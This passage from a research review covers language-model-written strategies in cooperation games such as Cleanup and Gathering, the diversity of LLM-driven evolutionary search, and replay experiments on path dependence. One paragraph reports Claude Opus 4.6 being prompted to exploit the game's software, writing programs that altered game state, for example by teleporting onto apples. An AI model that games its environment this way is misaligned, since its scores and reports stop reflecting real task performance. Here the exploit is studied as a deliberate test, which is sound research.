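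Glass found a similar pattern with strategies written in prose. In his game, one player either splits 60 units equally with another or keeps everything. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' strategies and applies the first player's to make the choice. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each agreed with at least 78 of Opus's 81 decisions, so recognition didn't depend on one model. But in a population without exploiters, players who always shared earned as much as those who shared selectively, so unconditional sharing could spread by drift. One strategy prevented this by taking everything from players who supported exploiters. Another protected unconditional sharers by punishing anyone who would take from them. When Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting mixes, unconditional sharers nearly disappeared in about 80% of cases and survived in the rest.

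The setting favoured cooperation. Each extra unit of money is worth less than the one before, so receiving half the money once makes up for sharing it about five times.

There is also some evidence that language models can write programs that recognise similar ones without requiring identical text. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate based on similarity, and had it write the two programs in each pair separately. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 moves that followed mutual cooperation. But the prompt suggested tit for tat as a fallback, which could explain much of this cooperation. It also suggested counting how often the opponent's code contains the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT", a check that a defector could easily fool.

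The Kimi K2 experiments can't show how much readable code contributed, because they include no comparison in which agents couldn't see each other's programs. Tit for tat needs only the history of moves, which the programs increasingly relied on. The last round of the last match would be a good place to look for an effect, because strategies based only on past moves can't deter a defection there, but a program that reads its opponent's code can find the planned defection in advance and respond to it.

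## Searching for one program that all players share

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) gives every agent in a group the same program and has a language model improve it, whereas Kimi K2's agents each wrote their own program and adapted it to an opponent. Gallego's agents play sequential social dilemmas, which take place over many moves, usually on a grid. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced the term in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* because cooperation in real life is usually a course of behaviour rather than a single choice.

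### Gathering and Cleanup

Both of Gallego's games have ten agents and last 1,000 steps. In each step, an agent can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam.

In Gathering, an agent earns one point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back 25 steps later. Two hits from a tagging beam remove a rival for 25 steps. Firing the beam earns no points, but removing a rival leaves more apples for the attacker. In a two-player version, Leibo and colleagues found that learning agents became more aggressive when apples were scarce. When the payoffs to peaceful and aggressive agents formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

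Cleanup comes from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). Apples grow in an orchard only if a nearby river is clean enough, and waste keeps building up in the river. In Gallego's version, an agent gains one point for each apple and loses one each time it fires a cleaning beam. It also loses one point each time it fires a separate penalty beam, which takes 50 points from any agent it hits and removes that agent for 25 steps. Every agent benefits from a clean river, so each would prefer the others to clean it.

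### The search loop

The search repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes a Python function that takes the full state of the game and an agent's number, and returns that agent's next move.
2. A checker rejects code that tries to open files or use the network, and a 50-step trial catches crashes. If the code fails, the model tries again, up to three times.
3. All ten agents run the program in five games with different random seeds.
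4. The model receives its code and the results, and writes a new version.

This resembles evolutionary search with a population of one, where the model's rewriting serves as mutation and the group's score serves as fitness. Because all ten agents change program together, the score doesn't depend on which other programs exist. Each program's fitness is therefore fixed, as in AlphaEvolve's search for matrix algorithms, even though the game is a social dilemma.

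### Measuring how well a group does

Gallego uses four measures from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). In the definitions, R is an agent's total reward over a game and N is the number of agents.

- Efficiency is the sum of all agents' rewards divided by the number of steps.
- Equality is 1 − D/(2N × the sum of all R), where D adds up the difference between R for agent i and R for agent j over every ordered pair. It equals 1 when everyone earns the same.
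- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect rewards. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500.
- Peace is the average number of agents that are in play and not tagged out.

None of these measures is enough alone. Equality falls below zero if some agents lose enough points. For example, two agents with 10 and −4 points have an equality of −0.17. Equality can also be perfect when the whole group does badly, such as when everyone cleans and nobody eats. Efficiency can rise when agents fight. Perolat and colleagues found that learning agents in a harvesting game became more efficient as peace declined, because tagged agents couldn't deplete the apples.

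### A bare score or richer feedback

Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. One included only the model's previous code and the average reward per agent. The other added the four social measures and their definitions. In both cases, Gallego instructed the model to maximize the reward per agent. The table gives average efficiency over three runs, each with three rewrites after the first program.

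| | Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program, no feedback | 1.85 | 3.71 | −1.01 | 0.45 |
| Average reward only | 3.47 | 4.58 | 1.14 | 1.79 |
| Reward and social measures | 3.53 | 4.59 | 1.37 | 2.75 |

A hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple and never cleans scored 1.29 in Gathering and 0.10 in Cleanup. GEPA, which rewrote the prompt instead of the program and used only the reward as feedback, scored 3.45 in Gathering and 0.77 in Cleanup with Gemini.

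The richer feedback helped most in Cleanup, where it also raised equality from 0.13 to 0.54 with Gemini. Gallego explains this with what he calls feedback aliasing. A low reward in Cleanup can mean that too few agents are cleaning or that too many are, and these problems need opposite corrections. Low sustainability suggests too few cleaners, while low equality suggests too many. The programs fit this explanation, since the model wrote schedules that assigned more cleaners as pollution rose when it had the social measures, while one program written without them only ever let the same four agents clean.

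The evidence is suggestive at best. With only three runs, the ranges overlap in every comparison, including Gemini's in Cleanup (1.16 to 2.57 without the social measures and 1.44 to 3.49 with them). A simpler explanation for Gemini's tie in Gathering is that both kinds of feedback had brought it close to the most apples the map allows. The map has about 120 places where apples grow, each usable once every 25 steps, so the group can collect at most about 4.8 apples per step.

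### Searching over the whole pipeline

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) adds a second loop around the first. Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, edits the prompt, the feedback, the library of helper functions, and settings such as the number of rewrites. Another model then uses the edited pipeline to write programs. The system keeps an edit only if the resulting program scores higher on a separate set of seeds.

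The target was either efficiency or the total reward of the worst-off agent. The table gives averages for Cleanup, with two search runs per target.

| Program writer and pipeline | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, hand-designed | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini, searched for efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini, searched for the worst-off | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
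| Sonnet, hand-designed | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Sonnet, searched for efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Sonnet, searched for the worst-off | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With a similar number of evaluations, GEPA reached an efficiency of only 1.34 with Gemini and 1.04 with Sonnet. In Gathering, which had four agents this time, the pipeline search raised efficiency from 2.04 to 2.49 with Gemini and from 0.03 to 2.52 with Sonnet.

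The hand-designed pipeline may be better than the table suggests, because it averaged 2.75 with Gemini in Cleanup in the earlier study it came from. The final scores are also slightly too high, because the system used the same scores to choose which edits to keep, and scores can vary widely between seeds. One unchanged pipeline gave the worst-off agent 295 points on one set of seeds and 100 on another. But the improved pipelines also had a high average efficiency, about 2.5 to 3.0, across all the programs they produced, so lucky selection doesn't explain all of the gains.

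With Gemini, protecting the worst-off agent barely reduced efficiency. Searching for efficiency alone left some agents with scores far below zero while the group as a whole did well. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) reports a similar problem in small language models trained on a team's total reward. In one cooking game, the team earned a high reward with one agent doing all the work while its partner idled.

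### How one program assigns different jobs

The agents all run the same program but can behave differently, because each passes its own number to it. The best program from the efficiency search ranks agents by number and assigns the lowest-numbered agents to clean. Agents 0 and 1 always clean, others join them as waste increases, and all ten clean when waste exceeds 35%.

The best program from the search for the worst-off agent rotates the work. Every 50 steps, it calculates

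role = (agent number + number of completed 50-step periods) mod 10

and agents with roles 1, 4 and 8 clean. Agents 1, 4 and 8 therefore start, agents 0, 3 and 7 take over at step 50, and so on. Over 1,000 steps, each agent has every role twice and spends 300 steps on cleaning duty. The agents need no messages or memory to organise this, only their numbers and a shared clock.

Three of the four searches that optimized for the worst-off agent produced such a rotation. The fourth produced a program in which all agents clean together when waste exceeds 22% and return to the orchard when it drops below 8%. None of the four searches that optimized for efficiency in Cleanup produced an explicit fairness mechanism.

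### Would one agent gain by switching?

These scores measure what happens when all agents adopt the same program. Neither study tests whether a single agent would gain by switching to selfish code, so the scores don't show whether the program is a Nash equilibrium. Gallego calls the cooperation "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality".

A simplified version of Cleanup shows the difference. Suppose each of ten agents is due to clean once. An agent that cleans loses 20 points and makes 100 apples grow, which all ten agents share equally.

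| Agents that clean | Each cleaner earns | Each non-cleaner earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | – | 800 |
| 9 | 70 | 90 | 720 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

A search over shared programs compares the first row with the last and chooses cleaning. The single-deviator test compares the first two rows. Universal cleaning fails this test because an agent that stops cleaning gains 10 points, even though the group loses 80.

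Hughes and colleagues extend this comparison to every level of cooperation with a Schelling diagram, which plots what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of other cooperators. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) includes one for its own version of Cleanup, using agents trained by reinforcement learning. Apples grew only when at least three agents cleaned, but once enough others were cleaning, an agent earned more by defecting. Agents trained only on their own individual rewards earned practically nothing as a group.

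### What the published programs suggest

The best program in the efficiency results fails a test of stability, because its worst-off agent could do better by not following it. That agent finishes with −182 points, but it could finish with zero by standing still for the whole game, as long as nobody fired the penalty beam at it. The published excerpt contains no rule for doing so. The program would also make shirking easier, because it assigns other agents to clean as waste rises.

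The rotating program is harder to judge. In its best run, agents earned an average of 319 points while collecting apples for 700 steps, or at least 0.46 points per collecting step. An agent that skipped its cleaning duty could collect for all 1,000 steps. It would earn more unless the lost cleaning and the extra competition for apples reduced its harvest per step by more than 30%. A drop that large seems unlikely, since a Sonnet program that normally uses two cleaners at a time instead of three was only 8% less efficient. But the two programs differ in other ways, so only a direct test would settle the question.

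A program could deter such an agent by detecting who skips cleaning and hitting them with the penalty beam. In the simplified example, losing 50 points would more than cancel the agent's gain. However, a search over shared programs does not reward this defence, because no copy ever deviates and every shot lowers the group's score. In Cleanup, the pipeline's rewritten prompt for the worst-off agent included an instruction to Gemini never to use the penalty beam. In Gathering, the best programs also never fire, so an attacker would face no retaliation.

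Gallego did put one agent against nine others in the earlier study, but to test cheating. He prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to exploit the game's software, and it wrote programs that altered the state of the game. An agent that teleported onto apples earned 34 points among nine agents that never cleaned and 1,000 among nine that cleaned. A free rider can therefore gain a lot from others' cleaning, although one that obeyed the rules couldn't collect apples nearly as fast.

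### Looking for the best deviation

A proper test would keep nine agents on the shared program and search for the program that earns the remaining agent the most reward. It should repeat this search for each agent number, since a program may treat agent 0 much worse than agent 9.

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) provide much of the method in *Code-Space Response Oracles*. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a program to beat the current mix of programs. The system adds it to the pool, calculates a new equilibrium mix, and repeats the cycle. They tested this on repeated rock-paper-scissors and a small poker game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, they played the final mix against 43 existing programs. Against the strongest opponent, it lost an average of 25 points over 1,000 rounds when AlphaEvolve refined each new program, and 67 when Gemini had a single attempt. The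 results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a quick search for a deviator could easily miss a good one.

A newcomer could disrupt cooperation even if it were unselfish. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had models independently write programs for games in which all players share the same reward. The programs did worse with one another than with copies of themselves because they relied on different conventions.

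The same could happen in Cleanup. Suppose one program always assigns cleaning to agents 0 and 1, and another assigns it to agents 8 and 9. If agents 0 to 4 run the second program and agents 5 to 9 run the first, nobody cleans. A population with an established rota may therefore resist some newcomers only because they follow a different rota, and it could reject a better rota for the same reason.

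## Diversity and convergence in programs evolved by language models

A new strategy can upset a cooperative population only if the mutation operator produces it. When that operator is a language model, the variety of its output determines how hard a test the population faces. Most research on that variety comes from mathematics, scheduling and programming contests. This research shows how narrow a model's output can become and what researchers gain and lose by widening it.

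### Code and behaviour, within runs and between them

Diversity of code and diversity of behaviour are separate quantities. Two programs for tit for tat can have no line in common and still make the same move in every situation, while changing two words in one of them can produce its opposite, which defects after cooperation and cooperates after defection. Researchers usually measure diversity of code with an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. They measure diversity of behaviour by running the programs or by recording their responses to a set of histories, as Willis and colleagues did with their behavioural fingerprints.

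Convergence also has two forms. Candidates within a run can become more alike as the search goes on, and separate runs can arrive at similar results. Either can happen without the other. For example, ten runs might each end with a single program, but a different one each time, or all ten might end with the same varied mix of programs.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that works like a count of the really different items in a set. For n programs, it starts from an n × n table with the similarity of every pair, from 0 for wholly different to 1 for identical, and divides each entry by n. The eigenvalues of that table, written λ, are n numbers that add up to 1 and reflect how the set splits into groups. The score is

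exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

where 0 ln 0 counts as 0. For four identical strategies, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 1. For four wholly different strategies, each eigenvalue is 1/4 and the score is 4. Three copies of one strategy and a single wholly different one give eigenvalues of 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and a score of about 1.8.

The average difference between pairs is a simpler measure, but it barely changes once a set is fairly varied. If a large set splits into equal groups that have nothing in common, going from four groups to eight raises the average difference only from 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles from 4 to 8.

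The result depends on the similarity function, which the user has to choose. The table gives the score for tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift, always cooperate and always defect under three similarity functions. In the last two rows, similarity is the share of moves on which two strategies agree over ten rounds.

| Similarity function | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Any difference in the rules counts as complete | 4.0 |
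| Moves against a player who always defects | 2.6 |
| Moves against a player who always cooperates | 1.8 |

Against an unconditional cooperator, the three strategies that open with cooperation all make the same moves, so they count as one. The same would happen in a cooperative population, where a researcher who compared only the players' moves could not tell tit for tat from always cooperate. The difference between those two strategies decides whether a defector can invade, so a measure of behaviour is useful for studying cooperation only if the test opponents include some that defect.

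### Three hundred mutations without selection

When an evolving population loses variety, selection and mutation are both possible causes. Gurkan and colleagues removed selection to see what mutation does alone. They had a language model change a program, then change the resulting program, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid program, regardless of quality.

The programs steer an agent around a grid. They are written in a small language whose elements include conditions, loops, four tests for what lies ahead or to the side, and four actions. For each program, the researchers also recorded a skeleton, which keeps the conditions and loops but replaces every action, direction and test with a blank. Two programs that differ only in whether they turn left or right at a wall therefore have the same skeleton.

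The main experiment used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs, for 150 chains in total. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains repeated an earlier skeleton. The median chain had about 10 skeletons. Chains made with a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, averaged about 143 skeletons and 270 different programs, so the small programming language did not cause the model's low diversity.

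The 93% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because a chain that keeps one skeleton and changes only the details counts as returning to a known structure at every step. Changes in detail can still matter a lot in a game. For example, a program with the structure "if the opponent cooperated last time, make one move; otherwise, make another" can be always cooperate, tit for tat, always defect or the reverse of tit for tat, depending on the two moves. A mutation operator confined to this skeleton could therefore take a population from cooperation to defection and back, but it could never produce tit for two tats, which has to check two earlier moves.

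Exact repeats are stronger evidence. In 71% of the chains, the model wrote fewer than 100 different programs in 300 steps, so at least two-thirds of the mutations reproduced earlier code word for word. Gurkan and colleagues list not measuring behaviour as a limitation, but identical programs behave the same way, so most mutations in these chains can't have added new behaviour.

### Prompts, models and cycles

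Small changes in wording had large and unpredictable effects. The researchers repeated four of the prompts 30 times each from one starting program, with these average results:

| Instruction to the model | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
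| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The first prompt matched random mutation. The last one asks for a small change, so predictably the structure hardly changed, but it also produced few different programs. Results for the same prompt varied little between repeats. Only a few of the 50 prompts kept the model exploring, and prompts that mean nearly the same thing to a person sometimes gave very different results.

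The variety of programs also differed across the seven models the researchers tried, with one chain per model for each of the four prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote as few as six programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225 skeletons, and in its most varied chain it never repeated a program. Both models tested with and without reasoning explored more with it. One chain per prompt gives only a rough ranking, but the results show that narrow mutation isn't inevitable.

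Many of the chains ended in short cycles. In one, the model alternated between the same two programs for most of the 300 steps. In an evolving population, such a cycle would mean that the resident keeps producing the same mutant, which, if it survives, mutates back into the resident. If that mutant earns less than the resident, a log of the run would contain hundreds of failed invasions by the same strategy.

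A chain follows a single line of descent in one unusual programming language, and populations that start from many programs may keep more variety. Gurkan and colleagues leave open whether selection could also push a model away from the forms it tends to produce. They recommend running such chains before an experiment to find a prompt that keeps producing new programs. None of the cooperation studies described so far reports doing this.

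### Convergence in Core War

In Digital Red Queen, where programs fight their predecessors in Core War, separate runs converged in behaviour while their code stayed different. Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs, each from a different human-written program, and used GPT-4.1 mini for every mutation. After each round, they tested each run's champion in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written programs. They represented each champion's behaviour by its 317 scores and its code by an embedding of its text.

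Over the rounds, the variance in behaviour between runs decreased, while the variance in code stayed about the same. Within each run, the champions also changed less from one round to the next, partly because the list of opponents kept growing. The convergence between runs had no such simple explanation, and Kumar and colleagues compare it to how eyes evolved separately in different animals.

The effect is weak and appears in the average over many runs, but not in every run. The researchers fitted a logarithmic curve to the decline, which implies that the variance falls as much between rounds 1 and 10 as it does between rounds 10 and 100.

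Some of the convergence may also result from the champions getting better. If two programs each defeat 80% of the opponents, at least 60% of the opponents must lose to both, whatever tactics the programs use. A list of scores records how well a program did against each opponent, but different tactics can lead to the same score.

This pattern is nearly the reverse of the one in the mutation chains, where code converged without any selection. Kumar and colleagues think selection for function caused the convergence in Core War, and the continued variety of the code supports this explanation. But the variety doesn't rule out mutation as a cause, because GPT-4.1 mini may produce certain tactics more often than others and still write them in many ways. Runs with the same prompts but random selection would show how much the model contributes to the convergence.

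### What carries over to games that reward cooperation

Researchers have reason to expect separate Core War runs to converge on similar results, because the players divide a fixed total of points and a robust program does well against most opponents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, selection can favour either tit for tat or always defect, depending on how common each already is. Two runs with the same rules and model could therefore end with opposite outcomes.

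Similar results across runs wouldn't be evidence of cooperation. In Willis and colleagues' simulations with groups of 64, the populations produced very similar results, and they mostly defected.

When Kumar and colleagues had each new program in Digital Red Queen face the last ten champions instead of only the latest, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77%. In a social dilemma, keeping a list of past opponents could also slow the drift towards leniency that undermines reciprocity. If every player also had to play a stored defector, tit for tat would no longer tie with always cooperate, because it earns more against defectors.

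Such a population would be more stable, but only while the stored defectors remain. A researcher would have to remove them and run the population for some time to learn how it fares without them.

### Does more variety improve the search?

Designers of evolutionary systems have tried many ways to prevent convergence, with mixed results. Variety helped in Core War. When Kumar and colleagues reduced Digital Red Queen's MAP-Elites grid to a single cell, keeping only the best program overall, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

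*HSEvo* (Pham, Doan and Huynh, 2025) compares four systems that evolve programs for standard planning problems. Two of them, EoH and ReEvo, are earlier systems. ReEvo has the model write down why one parent program did better than another. The researchers' own system, HSEvo, assigns the model different roles, including Albert Einstein, and uses a separate algorithm to tune the numbers in the best programs. The table gives averages over three runs. Higher diversity means more variety in the code, and lower scores are better.

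| | Bin packing, diversity | Bin packing, score | Travelling salesman, diversity | Travelling salesman, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 4.97 | 2.05 | 5.24 | 0.09 |
| EoH | 5.86 | 3.17 | 5.81 | 1.09 |
| ReEvo | 4.91 | 2.48 | 5.15 | 0.05 |
| HSEvo | 5.68 | 1.07 | 5.41 | 0.02 |

On two problems, EoH had the most variety and the worst scores, while HSEvo had the second most variety and the best scores. On a third, the two tied for the best score. Pham and colleagues conclude that a search needs to balance variety and refinement. The ranking is uncertain because each system had only three runs and the margins of error were often larger than the scores.

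Their diversity index also has a flaw. To compute it, they connect all the programs a run has produced into a tree, using the shortest possible links, and calculate the entropy of the links' shares of the total length. Halving every distance leaves the shares unchanged, so a tightly clustered set can score as high as a widely spread one. The maximum score also rises with the number of programs, so a system that writes more programs with the same budget could score higher without being more diverse. The researchers use a second index only to follow single runs. It groups similar programs and measures how evenly the programs are spread over the groups.

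In *QDEvo*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) write that existing systems still converge to uniform populations, and they propose an archive of unlimited size for programs that differ in meaning. *VendiEvolve* (2026) uses measures of the population's variety during the search to detect collapse and to keep unusual programs in the model's prompts. It reports better final results on circle packing, the problem of fitting circles into a limited space.

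The broadest test of such remedies found no consistent benefit. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, ran 12 simple search procedures on five tasks. New candidates became more alike as the searches went on. Filters that rejected duplicates or near-duplicates generally increased variety but rarely improved the results. In circle packing, where higher scores are better, the average was 2.44 without a filter and between 2.04 and 2.34 with one, although the margins of error were wide.

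Successful searches also lost variety. Sakarvadia and colleagues suggest that convergence hurts a search that has settled on poor candidates and helps one that has found good ones, and that it's hard to tell which is happening. The quality of the first 15 candidates did predict success. The researchers therefore used part of the budget for independent attempts and started the search from the best of them, which raised the scores of three established systems by 2% to 21%.

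### Novelty in 15 models

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that produce more novel candidates are better at evolutionary search. They ran each of 15 models twice on each of eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing and finding equations that fit data. Each run lasted 30 generations, with 10 new candidates per generation, for a total of 72,000 candidates across all runs. They measured a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate.

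Novelty had almost no relationship with the final result. The best predictor was how often a model improved on the best candidate so far, which explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's ability to solve the task without any search. Successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the possible solutions. Less successful ones jumped between distant regions, made an occasional large gain and then stalled.

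Greater novelty made an improvement more likely in generations where the candidates were already close together, but it helped little when they were widely scattered.

Zhang and colleagues also used a second model, which was worse at making small improvements, to write some of the candidates. The more candidates it wrote, the worse the results were on route planning and bin packing, with a weaker effect on prompt writing. This is some evidence that being better at small improvements leads to better results, though the two models probably differ in other ways too.

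### Going back to an earlier state

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PACEvolve*, link convergence to the contents of the prompt. Systems of this kind usually show the model a history of earlier attempts, most of which failed, and the model then tends to propose similar ones. Their system deletes weak ideas from the history and returns to an earlier state when progress stalls.

To detect a stall, it measures what fraction of the remaining distance to a target each improvement covers:

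R = (old score − new score) / (old score − target)

If the target is an error of 0, reducing the error from 10 to 8 gives R = 0.2, and so does reducing it from 1 to 0.8. The system keeps a running average of R that gives recent steps the most weight, and returns to an earlier state when the average falls below a threshold. It favours early states, so that the model loses most of the history that was influencing it.

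Yan and colleagues tested each part by having the model find the equation for an oscillator's motion, with ten runs per version. Deleting weak ideas improved the average and the best runs, but some runs still got stuck. Adding the return to earlier states eliminated the worst runs, but it made the best ones slightly worse because it interrupted searches that were refining a good idea. When two populations searched in parallel and could copy from each other, the average improved again.

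Restoring an earlier population whenever payoffs stop rising would be misleading in an experiment on cooperation. It would undo every collapse of cooperation, so the average payoff would look high even if cooperation were unstable.

The drawbacks of variety that these studies found also matter less in a test of stability. Except in Core War, variety counts as useful in these studies only if it leads to a better score on a fixed problem, so a strange candidate that fails wastes budget. When a strange mutant fails in a cooperative population, that is evidence that the resident strategy can resist it. A model that excels at small improvements may be good at finding nearby exploits, such as a Donor Game strategy that gives 64% instead of 89%, but much less likely to find one that requires a very different program.

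### Invaders that never appear

An experiment in Core War suggests how much a single model leaves out. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) extended Digital Red Queen to four parallel searches that exchange champions. The four searches used the same model in one version and different models in another (GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). In total, they made almost the same number of model calls as a single search.

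Donaghy and Rastogi found that a single search filled 63.0% of the cells in the grid of possible behaviours. Four searches with the same model filled 59.0% between them, and four with different models filled 80.6%. Adding other models therefore filled gaps that more runs of one model didn't, so many of the cells a single model left empty were for behaviours that were possible. The study had only a few runs per condition. The first two figures also appear to be averages over the four models, so the best single model may have filled more of the grid.

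A cooperative population can benefit from gaps like these. For example, when matches are short enough, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating can invade tit for tat. If the model never writes that player, tit for tat stays in place throughout the experiment, and the run looks the same as one in which the alternating player appeared and failed.

A strategy that survives only because no invader appears is much less stable than one that can resist invaders. Its survival depends on the mutation operator, and can end as soon as the researchers change the model or the prompt, or someone outside the experiment deliberately writes an exploiter. Agents in real use would face all three.

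A long run only partly removes the doubt. Suzuki and Arita's trials each had about 1,500 mutations. If a model wrote a successful invader once in 10,000 mutations, 86% of such trials would never contain one, and there would be about a one in ten chance that none of the 15 trials contained one. If 1,500 independent mutations produce no invader, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 500. The mutations are unlikely to be independent, though. If the model keeps writing the same 100 programs, the population has been tested against at most 100 different challengers, however long the run.

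A lack of invaders can also weaken a population over time. If the model never writes a defector, nothing stops unconditional cooperators from spreading by drift among the reciprocators. A population that has gone hundreds of generations without a defector may therefore be easier to exploit than it was at the start, even though its record of cooperation looks better. A model that writes only a narrow range of strategies can also leave out the ones that would restore cooperation after a collapse.

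Mutation chains can help show whether a cooperative population resists invasion or has only been lucky. A researcher could start with the population's resident strategy, let the model rewrite it for several hundred steps without selection, and calculate what each resulting program earns against the resident. If some earn more than the resident earns against itself, their frequency can be used to estimate how soon an invasion would begin. If none do, the best-reply calculation of García and van Veelen can show whether a better strategy exists. If one does, the population is stable against it only because the model has not written it.

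## How much the outcome depends on a run's history

Runs with the same rules and the same language model can end differently, because a strategy that could overturn cooperation may appear early in one run, late in another and never in a third. Path dependence means that a run's outcome depends on its starting population or on chance events along the way. Biologists also call this contingency, and *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins* uses both terms in this sense.

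### Starting populations and later chance

*Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* distinguishes history (different genetic starting points) from chance (which mutations happen to arise and succeed later). Both make populations diverge, but selection can make them converge again if only a few good solutions exist.

In a very large population of tit for tat and always defect, the starting share of tit for tat determines the outcome, because tit for tat spreads only above the 6% threshold described earlier. In a small population that starts near that threshold, a few chance copies of either strategy can reverse the result.

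To separate the two influences, a researcher needs several starting populations and several runs from each. If p is the chance of a given outcome from one start, and P is the average of p over all the starts, then

P(1 − P) = variance of p + average of p(1 − p)

The left side is the total variation in a yes-or-no outcome. On the right, the variance of p comes from the start and the rest comes from later chance.

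Willis and colleagues' 2025 experiment with ready-made strategies included 100 runs from each of two starts, so the formula applies. With GPT-4o's default strategies and no noise, aggression won 14% of runs from the equal start and 66% from the aggressive start. The total variation is 0.24, of which the start accounts for 0.07, or 28%. Chance events after the start account for the rest, which is unsurprising with only 12 players. If the two starts had been more extreme, the start would have accounted for a larger share.

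Most of the other experiments don't allow this calculation. In the Donor Game, each of the five Claude runs began with its own first generation, so nobody can separate the effect of the starting donations from that of later chance. In Willis and colleagues' 2026 simulations, all 100 runs per condition started from the same even mix. The close agreement between those runs shows that later chance mattered little, but not whether other starting mixes would have led to the same outcome.

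### Similar scores from different strategies

Two runs can also end with the same score but different strategies, such as tit for tat in one and always cooperate in the other. The title of one virus study, *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, indicates that biologists have seen similar patterns.

A population that scores lower on its own can still beat one that scores higher. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller evolved 20 separate populations of simulated robots that foraged cooperatively. The populations developed two communication strategies, depending on the order in which new traits appeared. The more complex strategy was less efficient, but populations that used it won when the researchers made all 20 compete.

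### Restarting evolution from a saved generation

A replay experiment restarts a recorded run many times from a chosen moment to see which outcomes were still possible. Microbiologists developed the method with bacteria, which they can freeze during an experiment and revive later. Researchers at Michigan State University distinguish these "analytic" replays from parallel replays, in which identical populations evolve separately from the beginning. Parallel replays measure the overall effect of chance, while analytic replays can show at what point in a run chance affected the outcome.

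Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, adapt the method to evolutionary algorithms in five steps:

1. Choose an outcome and a run that reached it.
2. Save the population at several points in that run.
3. Restart it many times from each point, with new random numbers.
4. Record how often the restarts reach the outcome.
5. Look for points where that share changes sharply.

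Each restart should end at the same generation as the original run, so a restart from generation 300 of a 1,000-generation run lasts 700 generations.

Suppose a population evolved to cooperate, and the run is then restarted 20 times from generation 3 and 20 times from generation 4. If 2 of the restarts from generation 3 end in cooperation, compared with 17 from generation 4, the decisive change happened between those two generations. If the true chances were equal, a gap this large would occur less than once in 100,000 experiments. A rise from 8 to 11 would be very weak evidence of a change.

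With these numbers, the original run would also have been lucky. The chance of cooperation from generation 3 is an average over every generation 4 that could have followed. If that average is 10%, the probability of reaching a generation 4 with at least an 85% chance of cooperation is at most 0.10/0.85, or about 12%.

The replays don't show what changed, which could be a new strategy, the loss of an old one or a shift in how common each strategy was. Ferguson and Lalejini suggest then running "engineered" replays, which start from populations that never existed. For example, a researcher could add generation 4's new strategy to generation 3 and change nothing else. If about 17 of 20 restarts then lead to cooperation, the new strategy is probably responsible.

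### A jump in the odds with no change in fitness

Ferguson and Lalejini demonstrate the method with ordinary genetic programming. Each population had 500 short programs, which had to classify a number as small, large or neither. A program's fitness was the percentage of 100 test cases it passed. Of 1,000 populations, 529 never got past 75%, and only three produced a perfect program within 200 generations. For each of those three, the researchers restarted evolution 100 times from every generation before the solution appeared, about 36,700 runs in total.

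In one population, the best fitness rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but the chance of eventually solving the problem barely changed. At generation 39, that chance jumped from 1% to 40% while the best fitness stayed at 75%. The solution appeared at generation 75. In another population, the chance jumped from 5% to 62% as the best fitness rose by one percentage point. In the third, the chance fell substantially at one stage.

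The cause of the jump at generation 39 is unknown. The population's dominant line of descent had no mutation in that generation, so the cause may lie in the other programs or in which of them reproduced.

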